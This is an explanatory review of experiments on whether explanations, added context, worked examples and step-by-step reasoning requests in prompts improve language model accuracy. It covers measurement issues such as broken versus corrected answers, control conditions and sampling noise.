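# Do explanations and added context reliably improve what language models produce?

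## What can be added to a prompt and how its effect is measured

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising the text given to a language model to get better output. A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. Companies that sell these models often advise customers to put more into a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* guide for its Claude models recommends giving the reason behind an instruction, and OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide recommends including background that was not in the model's training data. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers of AI products go further and work by the motto "context is all you need". In experiments, some additions raise accuracy a good deal, others leave it about the same, and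 some lower it.

### Prompts, system prompts and few-shot prompts

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, which is usually more than the user typed. The developer of an application places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. One of Anthropic's sample system prompts is a single sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python. OpenAI calls such instructions "developer messages", and its models prioritize them over the user's messages. The application may also add documents or earlier turns of the conversation.

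A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples of the task, such as three product reviews labeled positive, neutral and negative, followed by a fourth with no label. The usage goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

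GPT-3 was the same model for all of those three scores. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Further training (fine-tuning) can change them, but a prompt cannot. Brown and colleagues include this in their definition, in which the examples condition the model's output but no weights are updated. An added explanation or fact therefore works only while it is in the prompt, and how well it works depends on what the model learned in training. This is one reason to expect the same sentence to improve one model's output and worsen another's.

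### Kinds of addition

Experimenters have added text of several kinds, and it is worth keeping them apart, because a result for one says little about the others.

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "The answer is the copper wire, because copper conducts electricity and wood does not." |
| Reasoning request | "Think step by step before you answer." |
| Relevant fact | "The patient is allergic to penicillin." |
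| Misleading cue | "The patient came back from Kenya last week", when the illness is ordinary influenza |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph about canals, placed before an algebra problem |
| Instruction | "Give all distances in kilometers." |

Real prompts mix these categories. For example, Anthropic suggests telling the model never to use ellipses because a speech engine will read its reply aloud. This combines an instruction with an explanation. The same sentence can also belong to different categories for different questions. The trip to Kenya is a relevant fact if the patient does have malaria.

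An explanation added to a prompt can unintentionally hint at an answer. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, had models write explanations of single sentences in exam questions and then inserted them into the text. One question asks whether a court would admit a mother's testimony about a driver who offered to have his insurance pay her son's medical bills. The inserted explanation describes the testimony as crucial to establishing the man's liability and potential negligence. This wording hints at the answer option that the testimony is admissible on the issue of negligence, although the model that wrote the explanation had not seen the options.

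### Why an addition might help

The simplest reason added context can help is that it supplies information the model lacks. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of models that interpret medical images, information about the patient's clinical situation raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%. The models often based the diagnosis on the written symptoms and ignored the image, so the gain doesn't show that they got better at reading images.

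An addition can also make the task clearer. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions, asking each one 100 times with each version of the prompt. Removing a line that specified the answer format lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts by 8.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share it got right on most attempts. The line seems to have made the model's answers more consistent without improving its knowledge.

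The third possibility is that a longer prompt helps by giving the model more computation before it answers, whatever the extra text means. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so more tokens mean more computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that the model Kimi's score on problems that involve adding two facts rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens were placed as filler between the question and the answer. Filler before the question gave no gain on these tasks, which is consistent with the model using the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

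Repetition may help for a related reason. Most language models process text from left to right, so they cannot use the later words of a prompt when processing the early ones. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the whole prompt twice, so that they could use all of the first copy when processing each word of the second. Across 70 pairings of models and tests, accuracy rose significantly in 47 and fell significantly in none. In the most striking case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97% on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties.

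### Why an addition might hurt

More text also means more competition for attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token counts when it computes the next one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of attention that goes to the relevant evidence as

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score that the model gives the evidence and each $s_j$ is the score of some other token. Invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose the exponential term for the evidence is 100. A thousand unrelated tokens worth 0.01 each add only 10 to the denominator, and the evidence keeps 91% of the attention. Three near-copies of the evidence, worth 100 each, cut its share to 25%.

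Liu tested five small models with contexts that hid one statement of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821." One model's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% when statements in the same format filled the same space, some of them giving the river a different code. These models have at most 3 billion parameters and the task is artificial, so the numbers will not carry over to the best current systems. But the result suggests that added text reduces accuracy more when it resembles or contradicts the key fact than when it is merely long.

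An addition can also suggest a wrong answer. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, suggesting a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy in all five models tested. Attributing that diagnosis to a specialist lowered accuracy further, to 35.5% across the models.

Instructions carry a different risk because each one adds a requirement for the model to meet. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted facts in long stretches of Balzac's fiction and asked models about them, with and without an instruction not to make anything up. With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication rose from 74.1% to 89.8%. But the model also began responding that it did not know facts that were in the text, and its accuracy at finding them fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. Gemini-2.5-flash hardly changed on either measure.

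### Corrected and broken answers

To measure the effect of an addition, an experimenter needs a baseline: the result with the same model and the same questions when the prompt contains nothing extra. Comparing the two runs question by question then gives two quantities. Corrected answers are those that the addition turns from wrong to right, and broken answers are those that it turns from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues use the identity that connects them to accuracy:

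**New accuracy = baseline accuracy + share corrected − share broken**

Both shares are fractions of all the questions. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly at baseline, and adding an explanation to the prompt corrects 60 wrong answers but makes 40 correct ones wrong.

| | Right with the addition | Wrong with the addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 660 | 40 | 700 |
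| Wrong at baseline | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Suppose an addition to a prompt raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 70% to 72% by correcting 60 answers and making 40 right answers wrong. The two-point gain alone does not show how many answers changed in each direction. It would be the same if the addition had corrected 20 answers and broken none, or corrected all 300 wrong answers and broken 280 right ones.

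Inserting explanations can change many of a model's predictions while barely changing its accuracy. In one case that Yu and colleagues report, inserted explanations shifted a model's accuracy by 0.1 points but changed its prediction in 19.1% of trials.

### Controls

A baseline shows whether an addition changed the output, but not which property of the addition caused the change. An explanation makes the prompt longer, adds words related to the topic and gives a reason, and any of these might account for a gain. Controls can separate these effects. One control uses filler of the same length to test whether length is enough. Another scrambles the words of the explanation, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the argument. A third uses a well-formed explanation of something unrelated, which keeps the style but removes the relevance. If the real explanation does no better than the scrambled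 one, its reasoning probably did not produce the gain.

To control for length, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops until it was as long as the repeated version. Accuracy did not improve, so the gain came from the repetition itself. However, counting tokens did help Kimi in *Reading Between the Dots*. The two experiments used different tasks and largely different models. Since neither result holds everywhere, the safest reading is that each project has to run its own length control.

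Controls can also mislead. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the distance they created between evidence and question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 hidden tokens, and the paper concludes that length does harm even without distraction. Liu applied the same masking to retrieval and compared it with leaving the filler visible. At 32,000 tokens, the model lost 46 points with the filler masked and none with it visible, which suggests that the masking caused the loss, at least in retrieval.

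Even blank space may affect a model's performance. On general-knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of whitespace lowered the accuracy of one of Liu's small models from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text of that length lowered it only to 57.5%. An experimenter who used the whitespace as a control would have concluded that almost any readable addition greatly improved accuracy.

### Repeated sampling

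Models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. If an experimenter asks it once with the original prompt and once with an addition that has no effect, the addition will appear to correct the answer a quarter of the time and to break it another quarter of the time. Counts from single attempts therefore overstate how often additions correct or break answers. To account for this, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected 20 answers per question in each condition, estimated how much change chance alone would produce, and subtracted it.

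The choice of questions is a second source of noise, since another equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources. It finds that two models compared only by their total scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must typically differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both steps. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's scores with and without an addition to the prompt.

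In the worked example, 100 answers changed. If each change were equally likely to correct an answer or break one, the gap between corrected and broken answers would have a standard deviation of 10. The observed gap of 20 is two standard deviations, just enough to pass the usual 5% threshold. If 300 answers had been corrected and 280 broken, the same two-point gain could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also test whether a gain has a consistent direction.

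### Averages and critical facts

A critical fact is one that makes the output harmful if the model misses or misuses it. Drug allergies are the standard example, and *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well models choose medication for hospital patients, lists overlooked allergies among the failures of leading models. If one of the 1,000 questions in the worked example concerns a patient allergic to penicillin, and that question is among the 40 broken, accuracy still rises to 72%, because every question has the same weight in the average.

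A prompt's wording can also have large effects on single questions even when the average is stable. Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that began with "Please" and with "I order you", and found no significant overall difference for GPT-4o. But the two wordings differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 attempts per wording, the gaps are far too large to be chance.

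Measured performance also depends heavily on the standard for a correct answer. GPT-4o beat random guessing by about 22 percentage points when a majority of the 100 attempts had to be right, but by only about 5 when all 100 had to be right, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. The stricter standard is the relevant one for an allergy, but a model can meet it and still make occasional errors. A model that misses the allergy in an average of 1% of answers has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without an error.

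## Explanations attached to worked examples

A few-shot prompt normally gives only a question and its answer for each example. In 2022 several research groups tried adding a sentence or two explaining why each answer was right. Two of the resulting papers gave rather different impressions of whether this was worth doing.

### Two experiments from 2022

In *Can Language Models Learn From Explanations in Context?*, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind wrote explanations for examples from 40 difficult language tasks and tested models with 1 billion to 280 billion parameters. They also wrote control texts, which Synced's *DeepMind Study Shows That Language Models Can Learn From Explanations in Context* (2022) lists as explanations with the words scrambled, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations that belonged to a different example. Real explanations helped large models more than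 the matched controls did, so neither extra length nor on-topic vocabulary can account for the whole gain.

The gain grew when the researchers selected or tuned the explanations using a small validation set (questions with known answers, kept apart from the test). According to Synced, tuning was especially effective only for the largest models. The best results therefore came from explanations that had already worked on similar questions, and finding those takes more effort than just writing an explanation.

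The DeepMind prompts put each explanation after its answer, as the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The models wrote no reasoning before answering, so any gain came from the explanations in the prompt.

Ye and Durrett (2022) reported less encouraging results in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They gave four models three tests of reasoning about a text, each with 250 questions. The first test presented invented facts about who is a student or a plumber and who spends time with whom, and each question required combining two of them. Adversarial HotpotQA asked questions about four paragraphs, two of them misleading. e-SNLI asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The prompts contained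 16, 6 and 32 solved examples respectively.

Ye and Durrett also varied the order of answer and explanation. In an e-SNLI-style prompt invented for illustration, the worked example pairs "A woman is slicing bread" with "A woman is making lunch for her children." The new question pairs "Two boys are swimming in a lake" with "Two boys are asleep."

| Version of the prompt | Text after the worked example | What the model writes for the new pair |
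|---|---|---|
| No explanation | "Neither." | An answer |
| Explanation after the answer | "Neither, because the bread could be for anyone." | An answer, then an explanation |
| Explanation before the answer | "The bread could be for anyone, so the answer is neither." | An explanation, then an answer |

When the model explains its answer after giving it, the only explanations that can affect the answer are those in the prompt. When the model explains first, its own explanation also affects the answer, which adds the separate effect of step-by-step reasoning.

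These are the accuracies, in percent, for the two strongest models, both from OpenAI:

| Model | Test | No explanation | After the answer | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Invented facts | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT | Adversarial HotpotQA | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| InstructGPT | e-SNLI | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Invented facts | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
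| text-davinci-002 | Adversarial HotpotQA | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | e-SNLI | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

The other two models, GPT-3 and OPT, did no better than InstructGPT. Putting explanations first lowered OPT's accuracy on the invented facts from 40.5% to 29.6%. Across four models, three tests and two orders, accuracy rose in 12 of the 24 comparisons with the plain examples and fell in the other 12.

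Ye and Durrett describe the gains for the three weaker models as small to moderate. That is fair for the better order on each test, but a developer has to choose an order before seeing the test results. Accuracy also depended on which examples went into the prompt. For some combinations, it varied between sets of examples with a standard deviation of more than 7 points.

The models' explanations were often wrong about the text they were given. When asked how many chapters a manga had, InstructGPT took the number 64 from a sentence about a different manga. On the invented facts, when the models explained before answering, only 72.8% of InstructGPT's explanations matched the text, against 91.6% for text-davinci-002. Even so, the explanations were more useful here for checking answers than as part of the prompt. When InstructGPT answered first, Ye and Durrett went through its five most likely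 answers in order and chose the first whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The DeepMind group tested across 40 tasks whether real explanations have an effect that imitations lack. Ye and Durrett asked whether explanations help enough to rely on in a particular task. An average gain is compatible with a loss on one test, such as InstructGPT's 15-point drop on e-SNLI. Both papers found the clearest benefit in the more capable models.

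Ye and Durrett were mainly puzzled that other work from that period had reported large gains. They attributed the difference to the tasks. The large gains had come from program-like problems such as adding integers, where an explanation is a procedure to follow, whereas answering their own questions required reading.

### Explanations from people and from models

By 2026 a developer could have a model write the explanations very cheaply. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written explanations with human ones on six benchmarks of 168 to 310 questions each. Two of the benchmarks, ECQA (common-sense questions with five answer options) and e-SNLI, come with human explanations. In SNARKS, the model has to pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences. The other three cover true-or-false logical expressions, judgments about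 what caused an event in a short story, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained six examples, drawn from questions that the same model had answered wrongly without any examples. The researchers expected a model's own errors to make the most instructive examples, and questions it had answered correctly did work less well.

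For self-explanations, the tested model received the correct answer and wrote a three-step justification. For external explanations, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, wrote a short explanation of the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four tested models and five runs. The last column shows accuracy with a prompt that had no examples and asked the model to think step by step.

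| Benchmark | Examples only | Self | Human | By GPT-4o-mini | By o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm) | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| Logical expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
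| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

Explanations beat plain examples in 12 of 20 comparisons and did worse in 8. GPT-4o-mini's explanations did best overall, raising average accuracy from 68.6% to 77.0%. But nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from the two benchmarks on sarcasm and logical expressions. The gain on the other four averaged 1.5 points.

Explanations by o3-mini raised the sarcasm score from 58.7% to 81.4%, but something about the plain examples may have been unhelpful. With those examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In one SNARKS prompt that Dhaini and colleagues print, all six examples have the answer (b), which can easily happen when the examples are a model's own errors and the model tends to answer (a).

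The prompts with external explanations also told the model to write an explanation before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples had already raised accuracy on sarcasm to 75.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model writing its own explanation, and a smaller part from the content of the explanations it was given.

On e-SNLI, explanations written by o3-mini lowered average accuracy from 72.4% to 60.8%. The drop came from Llama-3.3-70B, which fell from 73.5% to 43.5%, and Mistral-7B, which fell from 67.9% to 47.2%. GPT-4o-mini improved by about 3 points. The drop is probably due to how the researchers requested the explanations. They asked for one sentence connecting the two statements and told the explainer not to hint at the label, whereas for the other benchmarks they asked for an explanation of the correct answer.

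One result concerns a pair of sentences about a man dressed for cooler weather. The correct label is that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. But o3-mini's explanation describes the second as highlighting something the first covers in more detail, which a reader would take to mean that it follows. The human explanation is no better, since it calls the two descriptions the same.

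Human explanations lowered accuracy on ECQA from 79.1% to 77.3%. This drop is too small to conclude that they do harm. Most of it comes from Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with human explanations varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. Still, the result is evidence against treating human explanations as the gold standard. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models judge the reporting of medical trials. With one example in the prompt, a human explanation worked better than a machine-written one. But machine-written explanations were available for five examples, and the prompt that used all five was the most accurate.

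Self-explanations were the weakest source, beating plain examples on only two of the six benchmarks. A flaw in their prompt may be partly responsible. The instruction asked for the answer before the explanation, but the examples below it put the explanation first. In one of the printed cases, Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction and answered first. Order made a large difference in Ye and Durrett's results, so the gap between self-explanations and external ones can't be confidently attributed to their source alone.

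Length doesn't explain the differences. Self-explanations were often the longest, and those from Llama-3.3-70B averaged 116 words on GSM8K. Human explanations on e-SNLI averaged 11 words and did slightly better than any others on that dataset.

The GSM8K row is the hardest to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B solved 16.0% of the problems with no examples and 82.5% with six examples that supposedly contained no explanations. Six bare answers are unlikely to produce a gain that large. GSM8K's reference answers are worked solutions, so the plain examples probably included the working. If so, the explanations were added to examples that already had them.

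### Explanations attached to the wrong example

If a model uses the content of an explanation, attaching that explanation to a different example should make the model's answers worse. Dhaini and colleagues kept the same six questions and answers but replaced the explanations with ones from elsewhere in the same benchmark. They report the change relative to the correct explanations, and they also ran the same six examples without explanations. The figures below compare all three conditions for explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the result with correct explanations minus the reported drop. The figures differ from those in the previous table because the researchers selected these examples differently.

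| Benchmark | No explanations | Correct explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm) | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Logical expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal judgment | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

On logical expressions, correct explanations raise accuracy by 19 points, and swapping them between examples removes nearly all of the gain. On sarcasm, swapped explanations work almost as well as correct ones, which fits the suspicion that the examples mainly got the models to write out an analysis. On ECQA and e-SNLI, correct explanations make little difference or slightly reduce accuracy, but swapped ones reduce it by about 16 points compared with having none.

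Swapping explanations lowered accuracy more for some sources than for others. On ECQA, swapping changed accuracy by 0.2 points for both human and o3-mini explanations, but lowered it by 12.4 points for GPT-4o-mini's. No obvious property of the explanations accounts for this difference. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop ranged from 3.8 points for self-explanations to 10.2 points for GPT-4o-mini's.

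The researchers also borrowed explanations from a different benchmark, so that a common-sense question might come with a remark about people playing soccer. This lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 7.5 points on average. In one printed case, the question was about sanctions against a school, and the examples carried explanations from e-SNLI. Llama-3.3-70B produced a similarly irrelevant explanation, writing that the woman was probably on her way to an airport although the question mentioned no woman and no airport, and chose a wrong answer.

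Most answers were still correct even after this change. Accuracy on sarcasm questions was about 70% when the examples had explanations about logical expressions, compared with 61.4% when the same examples had no explanations.

### Selecting explanations by faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. It seems plausible that faithful explanations would make better examples, and Dhaini and colleagues tested this on the self-explanations with two automatic measures. The first averages three scores, each between 0 and 1:

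$$F = \frac{Q + S + K}{3}$$

The model generates at least five questions from the explanation, and $Q$ is the share that the explanation can answer. For $S$, the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and $S$ is 1 if the model's own answer then changes and 0 otherwise. For $K$, the model lists the five words that mattered most. $K$ is 0 if the model still picks an answer with all five deleted. Otherwise, $K$ is the share of single-word deletions after which the model responds that it has too little information.

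The second measure is a simpler yes-or-no test. The model edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a specific different answer, then answers the question again in a new session with the edited explanation as context. If it gives that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

Selecting the most faithful self-explanations raised average accuracy by 1.0 point under the first measure and 0.9 under the second, compared with random selection. Selecting the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points. On closer examination, these results appear to give only weak support to the idea that more faithful explanations improve accuracy.

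The overall result for the second measure comes mostly from GSM8K, where the least faithful explanations cut accuracy from 69.0% to 30.7%. On the other five benchmarks, the explanations rated least faithful gave the highest average accuracy, 73.7%, against 72.0% for the most faithful and 70.9% for a random selection. Choosing the most faithful explanations by the second measure also had opposite effects on different models, raising Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points and lowering Mistral-7B's by 40.

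Selecting an explanation also selects its question. When the researchers kept the questions and answers chosen by each measure but deleted the explanations, accuracy was still 2.7 and 2.5 points higher than with randomly chosen examples. Restoring the self-explanations added less than half a point. Most of the benefit of selecting by faithfulness could therefore come from a better set of questions.

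The two measures also disagreed about which explanations were faithful in 50.4% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would disagree with either of them. Some disagreement is expected because they test somewhat different things, and Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting it as uncertainty in the measurement. For someone choosing examples, a high score on one such measure is little evidence that an explanation will help. Trying the explanations on questions with known answers, as the DeepMind group did in 2022, tests directly whether they help.

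### Newer models

All four tested models date from 2024, and two are small even for that year. Dhaini and colleagues present the study as a controlled comparison, not as a test of the best systems, and cite cost as the reason for using four models, six examples and five runs. The benchmarks are also small. With 168 questions, as in e-SNLI, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone.

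Tests on other models mostly compare prompts that contain worked examples and their reasoning against prompts that contain no examples. They show how much of the combined benefit remains as models improve, but not how much of it comes from the explanations.

In mathematics, part of the apparent benefit of worked examples came from a scoring error, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer, but models without examples often put their answer in a box, and the software marked some correct answers wrong. Examples helped because they taught the model a format the software could read. With the scoring corrected, recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did no better with eight worked examples than with only an instruction to reason step by step. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B,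 still did better with examples.

In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues found that real explanations beat scrambled ones in their large models. Cheng and colleagues also tried a version of this control, replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX". This rarely lowered scores much, and the largest Qwen2.5 model sometimes scored slightly higher with the damaged examples. The later models seem to have ignored the examples and followed the instruction.

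Worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought without being asked. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models detailed solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by only 4% to 8%.

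Part of the trouble was that the example closely resembled the new problem. In one case, the example was a puzzle about forming two numbers from the digits 1 to 8, where it made sense to split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22, and the model copied the split anyway. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model first compare the two problems and extract a general lesson, then solve the new one without seeing the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, improved from 34% to 48% on AIME.

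Worked examples have helped more on logic puzzles. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models as recent as Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 with eight examples that included the reasoning. The examples raised accuracy in 14 of 16 cases on medium and hard puzzles. Among the new models, the smallest Gemma gained the most, rising from 65.5% to 85.2% on medium puzzles. The largest Gemma gained 1.3 points on medium puzzles and lost 1.4 on hard ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 gained 3.1 on medium and 5.1 on hard.

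Qiu and colleagues then added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and answers correct. On the hard puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score with no examples. The largest Qwen3.5 model's score fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Stronger models seem to need good examples less and to be less affected by flaws in the examples they get.

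Two other papers had similar results. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated the difficulty of texts. The first example for each level improved the correlation with the correct ranking by 0.080 when the model answered directly, but by only 0.016 when it was already reasoning on its own. Those examples did not include explanations. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested explanations separately by giving them to a small, 5-billion-parameter model in place of worked examples. The explanations changed neither its responses nor its accuracy, whereas the examples had at least changed the style of its responses.

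## Asking the model to reason before it answers

When the models in Ye and Durrett's tests explained before answering, they wrote a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps that comes before the final answer. A developer can ask for one with worked examples or a one-sentence instruction, and reasoning models write one without being asked.

### How a chain of thought works

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a model that writes out steps before answering can use its intermediate results later. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem in the computation it does before the answer begins.

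Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model gives 27. With a chain of thought it gets 9, in these steps:

| Text available to the model | What it writes next |
|---|---|
| The question | 23 − 20 = 3 |
| The question and "23 − 20 = 3" | 3 + 6 = 9 |
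| The question and both calculations | The answer is 9. |

Each step requires at most one subtraction or addition, but a mistake in one step carries into the next. If the model wrote 23 − 20 = 2, the next step would start from 2 and the answer would be 8. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

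Two controls tested whether the reasoning itself caused the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, equal in length to the equation it needed. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both controls did about as well as prompting with ordinary examples, so the gain in these models depended on writing actual reasoning before the answer.

### From worked examples to a single sentence

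Wei and colleagues prompted models to reason by showing them eight worked examples. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method only helped models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with examples that gave only the answers. On problems that took a single step, accuracy rose very little or fell.

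A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They then used a second prompt to get the model's final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

The sentence did not help with common-sense questions. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from a bad baseline. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asked for the answer, the baseline rose to 54.3%, and step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 52.3%.

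Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested nine requests to reason on six models in early 2023, using 198 questions about common sense, science and medicine. A score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect result. GPT-4's score rose from 0.71 without a request to 0.80 with Kojima and colleagues' sentence and 0.83 with a longer variant. The average across all six models rose only from 0.49 to 0.51 and 0.53, respectively.

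### Where the gains are

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest review of the method, *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer. The chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking coin flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would use as much for direct answers.

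In tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, asking the model to reason before it answered raised scores by up to 66.9 points on the GSM8K math problems, but the gains were close to zero on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Chains of thought mostly helped with carrying out the plan, but an ordinary solver program did this better when given the model's equations.

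Newer models show a weaker version of this pattern. *GIM* (2026) tested models at several levels of built-in reasoning, and going from medium to high raised logical reasoning scores about twice as much as world knowledge scores. Noticing that an allergy rules out a drug requires no calculation, so it looks more like the tasks where reasoning added little, though none of these averages measure it directly.

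### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

To find cases where reasoning hurts performance, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from the psychology literature on which people do worse when they think in words and gave versions of them to models. Reasoning made the models considerably worse on three of the tasks.

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. In the face task, it was shown a person and then had to pick that person out of five people who all fit the same verbal description. In the vehicle task, it had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the license plate uniquely identified each vehicle.

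| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces, accuracy | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles, rounds needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

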